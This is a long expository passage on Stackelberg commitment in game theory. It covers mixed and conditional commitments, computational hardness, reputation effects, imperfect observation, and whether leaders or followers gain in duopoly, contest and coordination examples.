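The idea of a promise kept only with some probability goes back to Schelling. Such promises seem to require a leader who acts last, but repeating the game can serve the same purpose. In *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022), the leader commits to defecting for the first half of a long series of prisoner's dilemma rounds and cooperating for the second half, as long as the follower cooperates throughout. With the payoffs used here, the follower then averages 1.5 a round, more than the 1 he would get if both always defected, and the leader averages 4. If she cooperated in only the last third of the rounds, the follower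 would average 1 and the leader 4.33, the same as with the random promise.

To find the best rule, the leader considers each action t that she might want from the follower. She first chooses the reply to each of his other actions that leaves him worst off. She then chooses the mixture to play against t that is best for her, among those that give him at least as much as he could get by switching to another action. This again takes one small linear program for each follower action.

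The U/D game shows how much each extra power is worth. If Row can make her action depend on Column's, she can commit to answering R with U and L with D. Column gets 0 either way, and if he settles the tie in her favour, she gets 3, the highest number in the table.

| What Row can bind herself to | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| A single action | 2 | 1 |
| Odds | 2.5 | 0.5 |
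| A rule for answering Column | 3 | 0 |

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer point out in *Commitment and Extortion* (2007) that circumstances determine which of these powers a player has. For example, a player who must act before seeing the other's move can't carry out a rule for answering it, but she may still be able to pay him afterwards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the method to leaders who can promise payments as well as actions. If payoffs are in money, the leader in the prisoner's dilemma can commit to defecting and to paying the follower 1 if he cooperates. The follower then gets 1 whether he cooperates or defects, and if he cooperates, the leader keeps 4 of her 5.

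### What is quick to compute and what is not

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Finding the best mixed commitment against one follower with known payoffs is tractable, because it takes one linear program per follower action and each is quick to solve. Finding a Nash equilibrium of the same game appears to be intractable. Nobody has found a method that is fast on every two-player game, and the problem is complete for a class called PPAD, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in the class. Finding an equilibrium with a particular property can be harder still. For example, it is NP-complete to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which the players' payoffs add up to more than a given amount.

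The leader's problem is easier than finding a Nash equilibrium, even though she has to anticipate the follower. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's mixture must be a best response to the other's, and one has to find out which actions each of them uses. One way to find an equilibrium is to check every combination of actions they might use, but if both have 20 actions, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations. The leader's mixture doesn't have to be a best response, because she has bound herself to it. She only has to find the follower's response, and he never needs to randomise, so she has 20 cases to check.

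This advantage disappears when the leader is unsure of the follower's type, meaning which of several possible sets of payoffs he has. For example, Column may be one of two types, the first with the payoffs in the table and the second with 3 instead of 1 when Row plays U and he plays L. The second type plays R only if p is at most 1/4. Row must commit before she knows which type she faces. At p = 1/4, both types play R and she gets 2.25. At p = 1/2, the first type still plays R and she gets 2.5, but the second plays L and she gets only 0.5. Committing to p = 1/2 is better if fewer than one Column in eight is of the second type.

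To find the best commitment, the leader has to consider every combination of follower responses, with one response for each type. With M follower actions and K types, there are M^K combinations, and she has to solve a linear program for each, as *Responding to Promises* (2024) explains. Two actions and two types require four programs, but ten actions and ten types require ten billion. A better method is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general, because the problem is NP-hard, and so is finding a sufficiently good approximate answer. This is true even when the leader knows how likely each type is. If she doesn't, she also has to learn from the responses she sees.

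Additional followers cause a similar problem, because once the leader has committed, they play a game among themselves that may have several equilibria. Coniglio shows that finding the leader's best commitment is NP-hard with two followers when ties are settled against her. The calculation is easier if the leader can draw everyone's actions jointly and privately advise each follower what to play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a linear program then finds her best commitment quickly for any number of followers with known payoffs. Each follower must find the advice worth following, but the leader no longer has to search through the equilibria of the game they would otherwise play.

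Even a single follower with known payoffs can be hard to plan for if he makes mistakes. Economists often model such a follower with quantal response, which assumes that he chooses better actions more often than worse ones. His behaviour then changes gradually as the leader's odds change, so her payoff doesn't drop suddenly at the point of indifference. But the graph of her payoff is no longer made up of straight lines, and *Responding to Promises* reports that no known method quickly finds the best commitment against him in every game.

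## What commitment is worth to the leader

In the U/D game, Row gets 1 in the only Nash equilibrium, 2 by committing to D and 2.5 by committing to even odds of U and D. In other games, she does no worse by leading if she faces a single follower, can choose her odds freely, and the follower breaks ties in her favour. Without these conditions, leading might hurt her, because it reveals her plan to followers who will use it for their own benefit.

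The general result, proved by von Stengel and Zamir (2010) in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, is that the leader in a two-player game does at least as well as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator randomly draws a pair of actions, using probabilities that both players know, and privately tells each player only their own action. Neither player can gain by disobeying. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two actions are drawn independently, so a player's own instruction carries no information about the other's.

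In Chicken, for example, a mediator could choose with equal probability among the three outcomes that avoid a crash. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so he is happy to obey. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. He expects 2 from either action, so he has no reason to disobey. Each driver averages 8/3, compared with 2 in the randomised equilibrium.

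With the mediator, the leader averages 2.67. Two times in three, the mediator tells the follower to swerve, and the leader is then equally likely to swerve or go straight, which averages 3.5. One time in three, the mediator tells the follower to go straight, and the leader swerves and gets 1. If she instead dismisses the mediator and always commits to even odds of swerving or going straight, the follower does equally well either way. She then averages 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie by swerving.

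The same steps work in any two-player game. P(t) is the probability that the mediator tells the follower to play t, and xₜ is the leader's probability distribution over actions when the mediator does so.

1. The follower is willing to obey, so t is a best response to xₜ.
2. The leader's payoff in the correlated equilibrium is Σ P(t) · u₁(xₜ, t), a weighted average over the follower's instructions.
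3. An average can't be higher than its highest term. Let t* be the instruction with the highest term.
4. If the leader commits to the odds that go with t*, then t* is one of the follower's best responses. With ties in her favour, he plays t* or something she likes at least as much, so she gets at least the average.

The proof doesn't rely on the leader being willing to obey the mediator. In equilibrium she must have no reason to depart from her part, but a leader who has committed can ignore this requirement. As Conitzer points out, deleting the constraints on her behaviour turns the linear program for her favourite correlated equilibrium into one for her best commitment, and deleting constraints can't lower the maximum. In Chicken, deleting them gains her nothing, because her favourite equilibrium already gives her 4. In the U/D game, the constraints rule out D, and deleting them raises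 her payoff from 1 to 2.5.

### When ties go against her

In almost all games a leader can turn a tie in her favour by changing her odds slightly. Here is one where she can't.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 5, 1 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Row commits to U, Column is indifferent between L and R, and she would like him to play R. But any probability she puts on D makes L strictly better for him, so she cannot make him prefer R. Her payoff from committing to U could be anything from 1 to 5, depending on how he breaks the tie.

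Von Stengel and Zamir showed that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs always form an interval like this one, which shrinks to a single point in games without such ties. The lowest payoff in the interval is at least her worst Nash payoff, and the highest is at least her best. In this game her Nash payoffs also run from 1 to 5, because U is her best response to anything Column does and he doesn't mind which column he plays. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee her the payoff from her favourite Nash equilibrium. If the two had been playing U and R, she could commit to U and Column could switch to L, although her commitment gives him no reason to.

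To find the bottom of the interval, we ignore responses that are never strictly better than some alternative, such as R here. If two responses always give the follower the same payoff, we assume he picks the one that is worse for the leader. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2018) calls the result the leader's commitment value, since it is the payoff she can guarantee against a follower who best-responds.

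### When the best commitment beats every equilibrium

Leonardos and Melolidakis also asked when the leader does strictly better than in equilibrium. They concentrated on games in which no strategy has more best responses than actions it mixes, so each single action has only one best response. In these games, if the leader's best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's response to it form a Nash equilibrium. If another action did better against that response, the leader could raise her payoff by moving a little probability to it, because the follower strictly prefers his response and wouldn't change it.

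Going straight in Chicken is an example. It is the best commitment, and it is also what the leader does in her favourite equilibrium. A leader whose best commitment beats every equilibrium must therefore be randomising, as Row is when she gets 2.5. (Committing to D also beats the equilibrium in the U/D game, but it isn't her best commitment.)

The result can fail if a single action does leave the follower indifferent, as Top does in this example from the same paper:

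| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −3, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | −3, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 3 | 3, −1 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the row player mixes Middle and Bottom and gets 3/7. Her best commitment is Top, which gets her 2 if the follower plays Right. She can make sure he does by adding a tiny probability of Middle. Top and Right are not an equilibrium because she would get 3 by switching to Bottom.

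In a completely mixed equilibrium, both players use all their actions with some probability. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that the leader can do strictly better than this by committing if her equilibrium odds do not also maximise her guaranteed payoff. Her payoff from those odds then varies with the follower's response, so some response gives her more than her equilibrium average. The follower is already indifferent between that response and the rest, so a very small change in the leader's odds is enough to make the follower choose it.

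In the randomised equilibrium of Chicken, each driver goes straight half the time and gets 2 on average. The leader averages 3.5 if the follower swerves and 0.5 if he goes straight. If she commits to going straight 51 per cent of the time, he swerves and she averages 3.51. Her behaviour has barely changed from the equilibrium, and he gets 1.98 instead of 2. Without a commitment she couldn't keep to 51 per cent, because once he was sure to swerve she would go straight every time.

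### How large the gain can be

In *On the value of commitment*, Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014) distinguish the benefit of committing to a single action, the benefit of a mixed commitment, and the extra benefit of the mixed commitment over the single action. They study the extreme values of these measures in several classes of games and their averages over randomly drawn games.

Commitment can multiply the leader's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game. The following table shows the payoffs from an example in Letchford et al. (2012), laid out like the U/D game, with a small number in the example set to 0.01.

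| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0.01, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 0.99, 1 |

U is slightly better than D for Row in either column, so in equilibrium she plays U, Column plays L, and she gets 0.01. By committing to D she gets 0.99, 99 times as much. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number can make this ratio as large as one likes. Almost all of the gain comes from committing to a single action, since committing to U and D with equal probability would raise her payoff only from 0.99 to 0.995.

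In other games, nearly all the value of commitment depends on being able to randomise. For example, a guard can watch one of two doors, and a thief can try either door or stay at home. The thief gains 1 at an unwatched door, loses 2 at a watched one, and gets 0 at home. The guard gets 1 if the thief gets in and 100 if he doesn't. If she commits to watching one door, the thief uses the other and she gets 1. If she commits to choosing a door at random with even odds, he expects to lose 0.5 at either door, so he stays at home and she gets 100.

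Committing first gains the leader a lot in the traveller's dilemma, a game that doesn't look especially contrived. Two travellers each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims match, an airline pays each traveller that amount. Otherwise it pays both the lower claim, plus 2 for the traveller who made it and minus 2 for the other. If one traveller claims more than 2, the other does best by claiming 1 less. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2.

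In the traveler's dilemma, two players each make a claim and both are paid the lower of the two. The lower claimant also gets a bonus of 2, and the higher claimant loses 2. If the leader commits to 100, the follower claims 99 and gets 101, leaving the leader 97. The leader does best by committing to claim 97, 99 or 100 with equal probability. The follower then claims 99, and both average 98⅓. Leonardos and Melolidakis note that the two players' payoffs are equal at the best commitment. They also note that this commitment is close to what people do in experiments, whereas the equilibrium is not.

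They also use this game to show that extra options can hurt a player in equilibrium. A traveller whose only possible claim was 100 would get 97, because her opponent would claim 99. If she could also make any of the other 98 claims, she would get 2 in equilibrium. This can't happen to a leader who can guarantee her Stackelberg value, because she can always commit not to use the new options.

*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) examines how often commitment matters in games where a sender learns a fact and reports on it to a receiver, who then acts on the report. For example, the sender could be a school that grades its students and may be able to commit to a grading policy. The paper finds that if the receiver has n actions to choose from, commitment is worth nothing to the sender for at least 1/nⁿ of possible preferences, which is 1/4 with two actions and 1/27 with three.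 The share approaches 1/nⁿ as the number of facts the sender might learn grows.

### Where the gain disappears or becomes a loss

In a zero-sum game, committing to her best mixed strategy gets the leader exactly her equilibrium payoff. John von Neumann's minimax theorem established that the most a player can guarantee herself when her opponent knows her probabilities equals the least he can hold her to when she knows his. Revealing her probabilities therefore doesn't lower her payoff, but it can't move a best-responding opponent in her favour, since his best response is the one that leaves her with the least.

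Committing to a single action can leave the leader worse off than not committing. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a unit from the other if the coins match and loses a unit if they don't. Either player can average 0 by showing heads at random half the time, even if the other knows they are doing this. A leader who commits to heads loses a unit every time, because the follower picks whichever side wins.

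Committing to her best single action can leave the leader worse off than in an equilibrium only if she randomises in that equilibrium. If she plays a single action in the equilibrium, she can commit to that action, and the follower's equilibrium response is still one of his best responses. If he breaks ties in her favour, she gets at least her equilibrium payoff.

Leonardos and Melolidakis extend the zero-sum result to weakly unilaterally competitive games, a wider class. In these games, a player who gains by changing only her own action never helps the other player, and if the change leaves her payoff the same, it leaves his the same too. The leader's commitment value, her payoff in every Nash equilibrium, and the most she can guarantee herself are all equal.

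Commitment can also be worth nothing in games that are not purely competitive. The guard with two doors gets 100 in every equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because she watches each door at least a third of the time and the thief stays at home. Conitzer describes a general result for security games, where a defender assigns guards or patrols to targets and an attacker picks one to attack. If a patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set, every best mixed commitment for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy for her. She can therefore use the same odds whether or not the attacker has been watching.

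Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. For example, suppose two friends each go to one of two cafés and care only about meeting each other. A third person gets 1 if she meets at least one of them and 0 otherwise. If everyone chooses at the same time, there are three equilibria. In two of them, the friends meet at a known café and she joins them, getting 1. In the other, the friends each toss a coin, and she meets at least one of them three times in four.

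Suppose instead that she commits first. If she picks a café, both friends may go to the other one, and each is right to do so because the other friend will be there. If she commits to even odds, they may go to the same café, and she meets them half the time. So the worst she can expect after her best commitment is 1/2, compared with 3/4 when she didn't commit. The friends aren't indifferent when they avoid her, so a small change in her odds won't change their choice. The two-player proof also fails, because a follower can't infer from the mediator's instruction to him what the other has heard. If the leader made both instructions known in advance, the followers might no longer want to obey them.

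### When the follower sees the commitment imperfectly

Everything so far assumes that the follower sees exactly what the leader has committed to. In 1995 Kyle Bagwell showed that even a slight error in what the follower sees can remove the value of committing to a single action.

In the U/D game, suppose Row binds herself to an action and Column receives a report of it that is wrong one time in a hundred. If Column is certain that she will choose D, he will treat a report of U as a mistake and play R anyway. But then Row would rather choose U and get 3, so his certainty would be mistaken. If he is certain that she will choose U, he will treat a report of D as a mistake and play L, and U is her best choice. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and it gives Row 1, the same as if she couldn't commit. Making the report more accurate doesn't help, as long as it is sometimes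 wrong.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, describe a similar result by Felix Vardy for a follower who can see the leader's choice perfectly but has to pay a small fee to look. If he is certain of her choice, he doesn't pay to look, and if he never looks, she has no reason to choose differently than she would if they moved simultaneously.

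Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied to Bagwell in 1997 that his conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. When the error is small, his game always has a randomised equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. In the U/D game with a 1 per cent error, Row chooses D 99 per cent of the time. A report of U is then as likely to be false as true, since 0.99 × 0.01 equals 0.01 × 0.99, so Column is indifferent and plays R about 49 per cent of the time. When the report is D, he always plays R. Given these responses, Row gets 1.99 from either action. Her payoff approaches the full 2 as the error approaches zero.

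The game has a third equilibrium in which she gets only about 1.01, so the reply depends on a reason to expect the favourable one. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players select among equilibria predicts the favourable one. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer give a simpler reason to doubt that the value of commitment disappears. Bagwell's and Vardy's results require a follower so sure of the leader's choice that he has nothing to learn by looking. In practice he will have some doubt about her preferences or rationality, so the information is worth something to him.

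A little doubt is enough in the U/D game. Suppose that one Row in fifty always plays D for reasons of her own, and the report is still wrong one time in a hundred. If all the other Rows chose U, a report of D would be about twice as likely to be true as false, so Column would respond with R. Every other Row would then want to choose D too. The equilibria worth 1 and 1.01 to her disappear, and only the one worth 1.99 remains. The same happens whenever the share of Rows who always play D is larger than the error rate.

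The kind of imperfection matters as well as its size. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a game between two firms in which the follower either sees the leader's output correctly or sees nothing, and the leader doesn't know which. She gets 6 without commitment and 7 with it. If he sees her output at least three quarters of the time, there is an equilibrium in which she gets the full 7. When he sees nothing, he expects her to have chosen the output she would commit to, and responds to that. Producing less would benefit her when he sees nothing, but he would usually see it, and her loss in those cases outweighs the gain. A follower who sometimes sees nothing is easier to lead than one who sometimes sees the wrong thing, because he can rely completely on what he does see.

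### Commitments inferred from a sample

A follower who has to infer the leader's odds from past draws makes a different kind of error, and Row's even odds in the U/D game do badly against him. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* proves that in most games that aren't zero-sum, if the best commitment is mixed, even infinitesimal uncertainty about the odds on the follower's part takes away some of its payoff.

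The leader can remedy this by staying a little short of the point where the follower is indifferent, and she can go closer to it as the sample grows. With 101 draws, Row gets about 2.36 by playing U 40 per cent of the time. With 1,001 draws she can play U 46 per cent of the time and get about 2.45, and with 10,001 she can play it 48.5 per cent of the time and get about 2.48. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* shows that the payoff from odds chosen this way approaches the Stackelberg payoff in general, and that the odds take almost no extra time to compute once the ordinary best commitment is known.

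Misreadings can also help the leader. In a zero-sum example from the same paper, she has two actions and the follower has three. These are her payoffs:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The leader's best commitment is even odds between Top and Bottom, which gets her 1/2 if the follower knows them. Suppose instead that he has seen a single draw and assumes she always plays that way. If he saw Top, he picks C, which gives her an average of 1 under her true odds. If he saw Bottom, he picks A, which gives her 1/2. Her overall average is therefore 3/4. She gains this advantage only when the follower's mistaken belief changes his response, and the paper proves that the advantage is limited. A leader therefore can't expect to gain much by hiding her odds from a follower who is trying to learn them.

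### Reputation instead of a binding device

A leader who plays many times may not need a contract or other binding device. Game theorists first studied this possibility in the chain-store paradox, in which a firm with branches in many towns faces a potential competitor in each. Fighting a competitor costs the firm more than tolerating him, but a firm that is known to fight may have few competitors. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, explained how a firm could gain such a reputation if its competitors weren't quite sure of its motives. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine generalised the argument in 1989.

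They assume that one long-lived player meets a series of opponents. Each opponent plays once, cares only about that round and knows what happened in all the earlier ones. The opponents also think it possible, though perhaps very unlikely, that the long-lived player is a type who always takes a particular action. In the U/D game, suppose a new Column arrives each round, and the first one believes there is a 1 per cent chance that Row is the type who always plays D. In fact she is an ordinary Row, who would gain a unit in any single round by playing U.

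Suppose she plays D in every round anyway. A Column plays L only if he thinks the probability of D is at most one half. The committed type is certain to play D, so when she plays D in such a round, the next Column's belief that she is that type at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. After six such rounds, the belief has risen from 1 per cent to at least 64 per cent, and it never falls while she keeps playing D. Every later Column therefore expects D with a probability of at least 64 per cent and plays R, so she gets 0 in at most six rounds and 2 in all the others.

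Let μ be the initial probability that the leader is the committed type, and suppose an opponent is sure to respond as the leader wants whenever it expects the committed action with probability above π. Each failure to respond this way multiplies the belief that the leader is committed by at least 1/π, so there can be at most log μ / log π failures, rounded down. If μ is 0.01 and π is 0.5, the maximum is six.

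The number of failures doesn't depend on how patient Row is, but what they cost her does. Suppose she values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. At worst, all the failures come at the beginning, and her average payoff, weighted by δ, is then

δᵏ · (payoff from the desired response) + (1 − δᵏ) · (lowest payoff in the game)

For Row this bound is 2δ⁶, which is 1.88 when δ is 0.99 and 1.06 when δ is 0.9. When δ is below about 0.89, the bound is less than the 1 she would get by playing the one-round equilibrium every time, so it no longer gives her a reason to build a reputation. As δ approaches 1, the bound approaches the 2 she could get from a binding commitment to D.

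The bound applies to every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Row need not play D every time in equilibrium, but she always could, so no equilibrium can give her less than she would get by doing so. Fudenberg and Levine later extended the result to reputations for randomizing between actions at particular odds, which would let a patient Row approach a payoff of 2.5. Such a reputation takes longer to build because opponents can learn the odds only from her past actions.

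The argument depends on opponents caring only about the current round. If Row met the same far-sighted Column every time, he might play L even when he expected D, hoping to persuade her to change. She could then keep getting 0 long after he came to believe that she would always play D.

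## What happens to the follower

In the U/D game, Column gets 1 in simultaneous play and still gets 1 when Row commits to D. If she instead commits to playing U and D with equal probability, he gets 0.5, and she gains exactly the 0.5 he loses compared with her committing to D.

This is because the two payoffs add up to 3 in either row of column R, but only 2 at (U, L). When Row commits to D, Column switches from L to R, which raises the total by one unit, and Row gets all of it. While he plays R, the total stays at 3, so moving probability from D to U raises her payoff by as much as it lowers his.

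Column can guarantee himself 0.5 on average, whatever Row does, by tossing a coin between L and R. His best response to any odds she commits to therefore gives him at least 0.5. Her even odds give him exactly that, which is less than the 1 he gets in the only Nash equilibrium. Leonardos and Melolidakis give exact conditions, for games where each player has two actions, under which the follower does worse than in every equilibrium. Column loses his guarantee if Row can see how the coin lands before she acts, so she can bring him down to 0 by committing to a rule for answering his action.

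### Two firms that choose quantities

The standard version of von Stackelberg's model has two firms that sell the same product. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 120 − q₁ − q₂ when the firms produce q₁ and q₂ units. Firm 2's profit is q₂(120 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest at q₂ = 60 − q₁/2. Firm 1's best response has the same form. If the firms choose simultaneously, each quantity must be a best response to the other, which happens only when both firms produce 40 units. The price is then 40, and each firm earns 1,600.

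If firm 1 leads, it can substitute the follower's response into its own profit function, which becomes q₁(60 − q₁/2). This is highest at q₁ = 60. The follower then produces 30, and the price falls to 30. The leader earns 1,800 and the follower 900.

The leader has gained 200 and the follower has lost 700. Buyers also gain, since they get 90 units at a price of 30 instead of 80 units at 40. If the follower kept producing 40, the leader would be making a mistake by producing 60, because the price would drop to 20 and the leader would earn only 1,200. But the follower would then earn 800, and it can earn 900 by cutting its output to 30. It therefore makes the cut, which adds 100 to its own profit and 600 to the leader's, bringing the leader's profit to 1,800.

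### Two firms that choose prices

Now suppose the firms sell similar but not identical products and set prices. Firm 1 sells 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ units and firm 2 sells 12 − 2p₂ + p₁, and production again costs nothing. Each firm loses customers when it raises its own price and gains some when its rival does. Firm 2's best response is p₂ = 3 + p₁/4. If the firms set prices simultaneously, both charge 4, sell 8 units and earn 32.

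If firm 1 leads, its profit is p₁(15 − 1.75p₁), which is highest at a price of 30/7, or about 4.29. The follower responds with a price of about 4.07. The leader sells 7.5 units and earns about 32.1, while the follower sells about 8.1 units and earns about 33.2.

| | Each firm in simultaneous play | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quantities** | 1,600 | 1,800 | 900 |
| **Prices** | 32 | 32.1 | 33.2 |

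The leader still does better than in simultaneous play, but the follower gains about eight times as much as the leader. Van Damme and Hurkens (2001), in *Endogenous Price Leadership*, give a short argument for why the follower gains more when the firms are identical. The follower could match the leader's price, and in this example both firms would earn about 33.1. It prefers to undercut slightly, which raises its own profit a little and lowers the leader's to 32.1. The leader can't earn less than 32, because it could have charged 4 and earned that much.

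In the linear model, the order is the same for both firms even when one has lower costs, and the firm with higher costs gains more from following. Firms with limited capacity are an exception. A follower that can't serve many more customers has less reason to undercut the leader, and if one firm is much larger than the other, both may prefer the large firm to lead.

### Why the order reverses

In both duopolies, the leader wants the follower to compete less aggressively, by producing less or charging more. The follower's response function determines how the leader can bring this about.

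When firms choose quantities, the follower cuts its output by half a unit for each extra unit the leader produces. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes, because a more aggressive move by one side makes the other back down. The leader therefore produces more, which lowers the price and hurts the follower. When firms choose prices, the follower moves its price in the same direction as the leader, by a quarter as much. These actions are strategic complements, meaning that each side matches the other's aggression or restraint. A leader who wants the follower to charge more has to charge more itself, which sends the follower extra customers.

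Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that when one of two identical players moves first, the leader earns more than the follower if the follower's best response falls as the leader's action rises, and less if the best response rises. So both firms would like to lead when they choose quantities and to follow when they choose prices. A seller whose pricing algorithm reacts to a slower rival's prices can have this follower's advantage.

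A theorem by von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, doesn't require the best response to move in only one direction. It has three conditions:

- The game is symmetric, so that exchanging the players' roles changes nothing.
- It has exactly one symmetric Nash equilibrium.
- If a player best-responds to each action of the opponent, the player's payoff moves in only one direction as that action increases.

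The follower then gets either more than the leader or less than in simultaneous play. In the quantity duopoly, for example, the follower could not have received 1,700, which is between the 1,600 of simultaneous play and the leader's 1,800. This gap was not apparent from earlier duopoly models. In an earlier version of the paper, von Stengel (2003) concluded that the players either both want to move first or both want to move second, which makes it hard for them to settle into different roles.

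The gap is easy to derive if the players choose from a range of numbers and the best response changes continuously. Let F(x) be the follower's payoff when the leader chooses x and the follower best-responds. Suppose F rises with x, as it does when the players set prices. (If F falls, as it does when they set quantities, the same argument works with the scale reversed.) Let N be what each player chooses in the symmetric equilibrium.

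1. If the leader chooses an x below N, the follower gets F(x), which is less than F(N), the payoff from simultaneous play.
2. If the leader chooses an x above N, the follower's response y is below x. Otherwise the best response would have to equal x again somewhere above N, and the game would have a second symmetric equilibrium.
3. The leader's payoff can't be higher than what it would get by best-responding to y. By symmetry, that is F(y).
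4. Since y is below x, F(y) is less than F(x), so the leader gets less than the follower.

In the price duopoly, the leader's 32.1 is below F(y), which is about 32.3, and both are below the follower's 33.2.

### When the players are not alike

*Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi, 2010) drops the assumption of symmetry. It assumes that there is one equilibrium under simultaneous play and one under each order of moves, that each player's payoff always rises or always falls when the other player's action increases, and that payoffs are smooth and have a single peak in the relevant choices. Under these conditions, three facts determine what happens to the follower: whether a higher action by the follower helps or hurts the leader, whether a higher action by the leader helps or hurts the follower, and whether the follower responds to the leader's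 higher action by raising or lowering its own.

The leader moves away from the simultaneous equilibrium in whichever direction makes the follower respond in the leader's favor. For example, the leader raises its action if it benefits from a higher action by the follower and the follower raises its action in response. Whether the follower gains depends on how the leader's action affects it. If higher actions by each player help the other, or if they hurt the other, the follower gains when it responds to a higher action by raising its own (complements) and loses when it responds by lowering its own (substitutes). If one player's higher action helps the other but the other's hurts the first, the reverse holds. Only the slope of the follower's response matters, because the leader isn't responding to anything.

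As with prices, each of two hostile countries raises its military spending when the other does, but here each country's spending hurts the other. A country that commits first therefore spends less than it would if both chose at the same time. The other then spends less too, and both are better off.

A leader can also gain by doing less work at the follower's expense. Suppose two farmers share a drainage ditch. If they put in G days of work between them, each gets a benefit of 12G − G²/2, and each farmer's own work costs him half the square of the days he puts in. If they choose simultaneously, each works 4 days and gets a net benefit of 56. If one commits first, he works only 2.4 days, knowing that his neighbour will make up part of the difference. The neighbour then works 4.8 days and gets about 49, while the leader gets 57.6. The follower loses for the same reason as in the quantity duopoly.

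In a contest, one player may gain by following while the other would lose by following. Suppose two players compete for a prize worth 90. The favourite spends x and the underdog spends y. The favourite's spending counts double, so the favourite wins with probability 2x/(2x + y). Neither player gets back what it spends.

| | Favourite's expected payoff | Underdog's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous play** | 40 | 10 |
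| **Underdog leads** | 50.6 | 11.25 |
| **Favourite leads** | 45 | 0 |

When the favourite and the underdog move simultaneously, each spends 20. If the underdog leads, it spends only 11.25 and the favourite spends about 16.9, which leaves both better off than in simultaneous play. If the favourite leads, it spends 45 and the underdog spends nothing. The favourite does better by following than by leading. Near the simultaneous equilibrium, the favourite responds to higher spending by spending more, while the underdog responds by spending less. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi find the same difference between favourites and underdogs in a broad family of contests.

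The effects run in opposite directions in a version of the price duopoly where firm 1 still sets a price but firm 2 commits to selling a fixed quantity at whatever price it will fetch. A higher price from firm 1 helps firm 2, while a higher quantity from firm 2 hurts firm 1. If they choose simultaneously, firm 1 earns about 32.0 and firm 2 about 34.5. When firm 2 leads, it restricts its output, and firm 1's profit rises to 33.3. When firm 1 leads, firm 2's profit falls to 33.2.

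The follower's profit of 33.2 is the same as when both firms set prices, because once a follower knows the leader's price, choosing its own price is equivalent to choosing the quantity that goes with it. That profit was a gain in the first duopoly, where the follower would have earned 32 in simultaneous play, but it is a loss here, where it would have earned 34.5. Whether following hurts a firm therefore depends on what it would have earned in simultaneous play, and not just on what the leader did.

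### Meeting, trusting and hiding

In some games, actions can't be ordered from low to high, or there are several equilibria to compare with. An example is the two friends who want to meet at one of two cafés, this time without the third person. If neither knows where the other is going and each tosses a coin, they meet half the time. If one goes first and the other can see where, they always meet. With a payoff of 1 for meeting and 0 for missing, the expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 1 for both leader and follower.

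The follower's gain is less certain if the friends prefer different cafés. Suppose each gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite café, 1 for meeting at the other's, and 0 for not meeting. The leader goes to her favourite and gets 2, and the follower joins her and gets 1. In the randomised equilibrium of the simultaneous game, each goes to their own favourite two thirds of the time and averages 2/3. The follower therefore does better than in that equilibrium, but worse than if they had both expected to meet at his café, where he would have got 2. His gain is similarly uncertain in Chicken.

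A follower can also gain because the leader gives up a way of exploiting the follower. In the trust game with Alice and Bobble, Alice declines to trust the system when it can defect, so neither she nor Bobble gains anything. If Bobble could bind the system to cooperate, Alice would trust it and each would gain $25,000. If Bobble could instead bind the system to odds, it would have the system defect one time in five, which is as often as Alice will tolerate. Bobble would then average $50,000, and Alice would only break even. As in the U/D game, the follower does better when the leader commits to a single action than when the leader commits to odds.

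In matching pennies, the follower wins every time if the leader has to show her coin first, but only breaks even on average if the leader can commit to choosing heads or tails with equal probability and keep the coin hidden.

### Which followers lose and which gain

Being the follower can also make no difference. If the same action is best for him whatever the leader does, she can't change his response, so she should choose her best action against it, as she would in simultaneous play. An ordinary commitment therefore changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma.

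The table below classifies games by how a best-responding follower fares compared with simultaneous play. The rows on substitutes or complements hold under the conditions that Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi set out.

| Follower's outcome | When it happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Loses** | The players affect each other in the same direction, and the follower's actions are substitutes | Quantity duopoly, shared ditch, underdog in a contest |
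| **Loses** | They affect each other in opposite directions, and the follower's actions are complements | Firm that sets a quantity after its rival has set a price |
| **Loses** | The leader picks an equilibrium that the follower likes less than the one he would otherwise have had | Chicken, if he would have gone straight and the other driver swerved |
| **Loses** | The leader commits to odds that leave him just willing to respond as she wants, with less than he had before | U/D game with even odds |
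| **Gains** | The players affect each other in the same direction, and the follower's actions are complements | Price duopoly, military spending, favourite in a contest |
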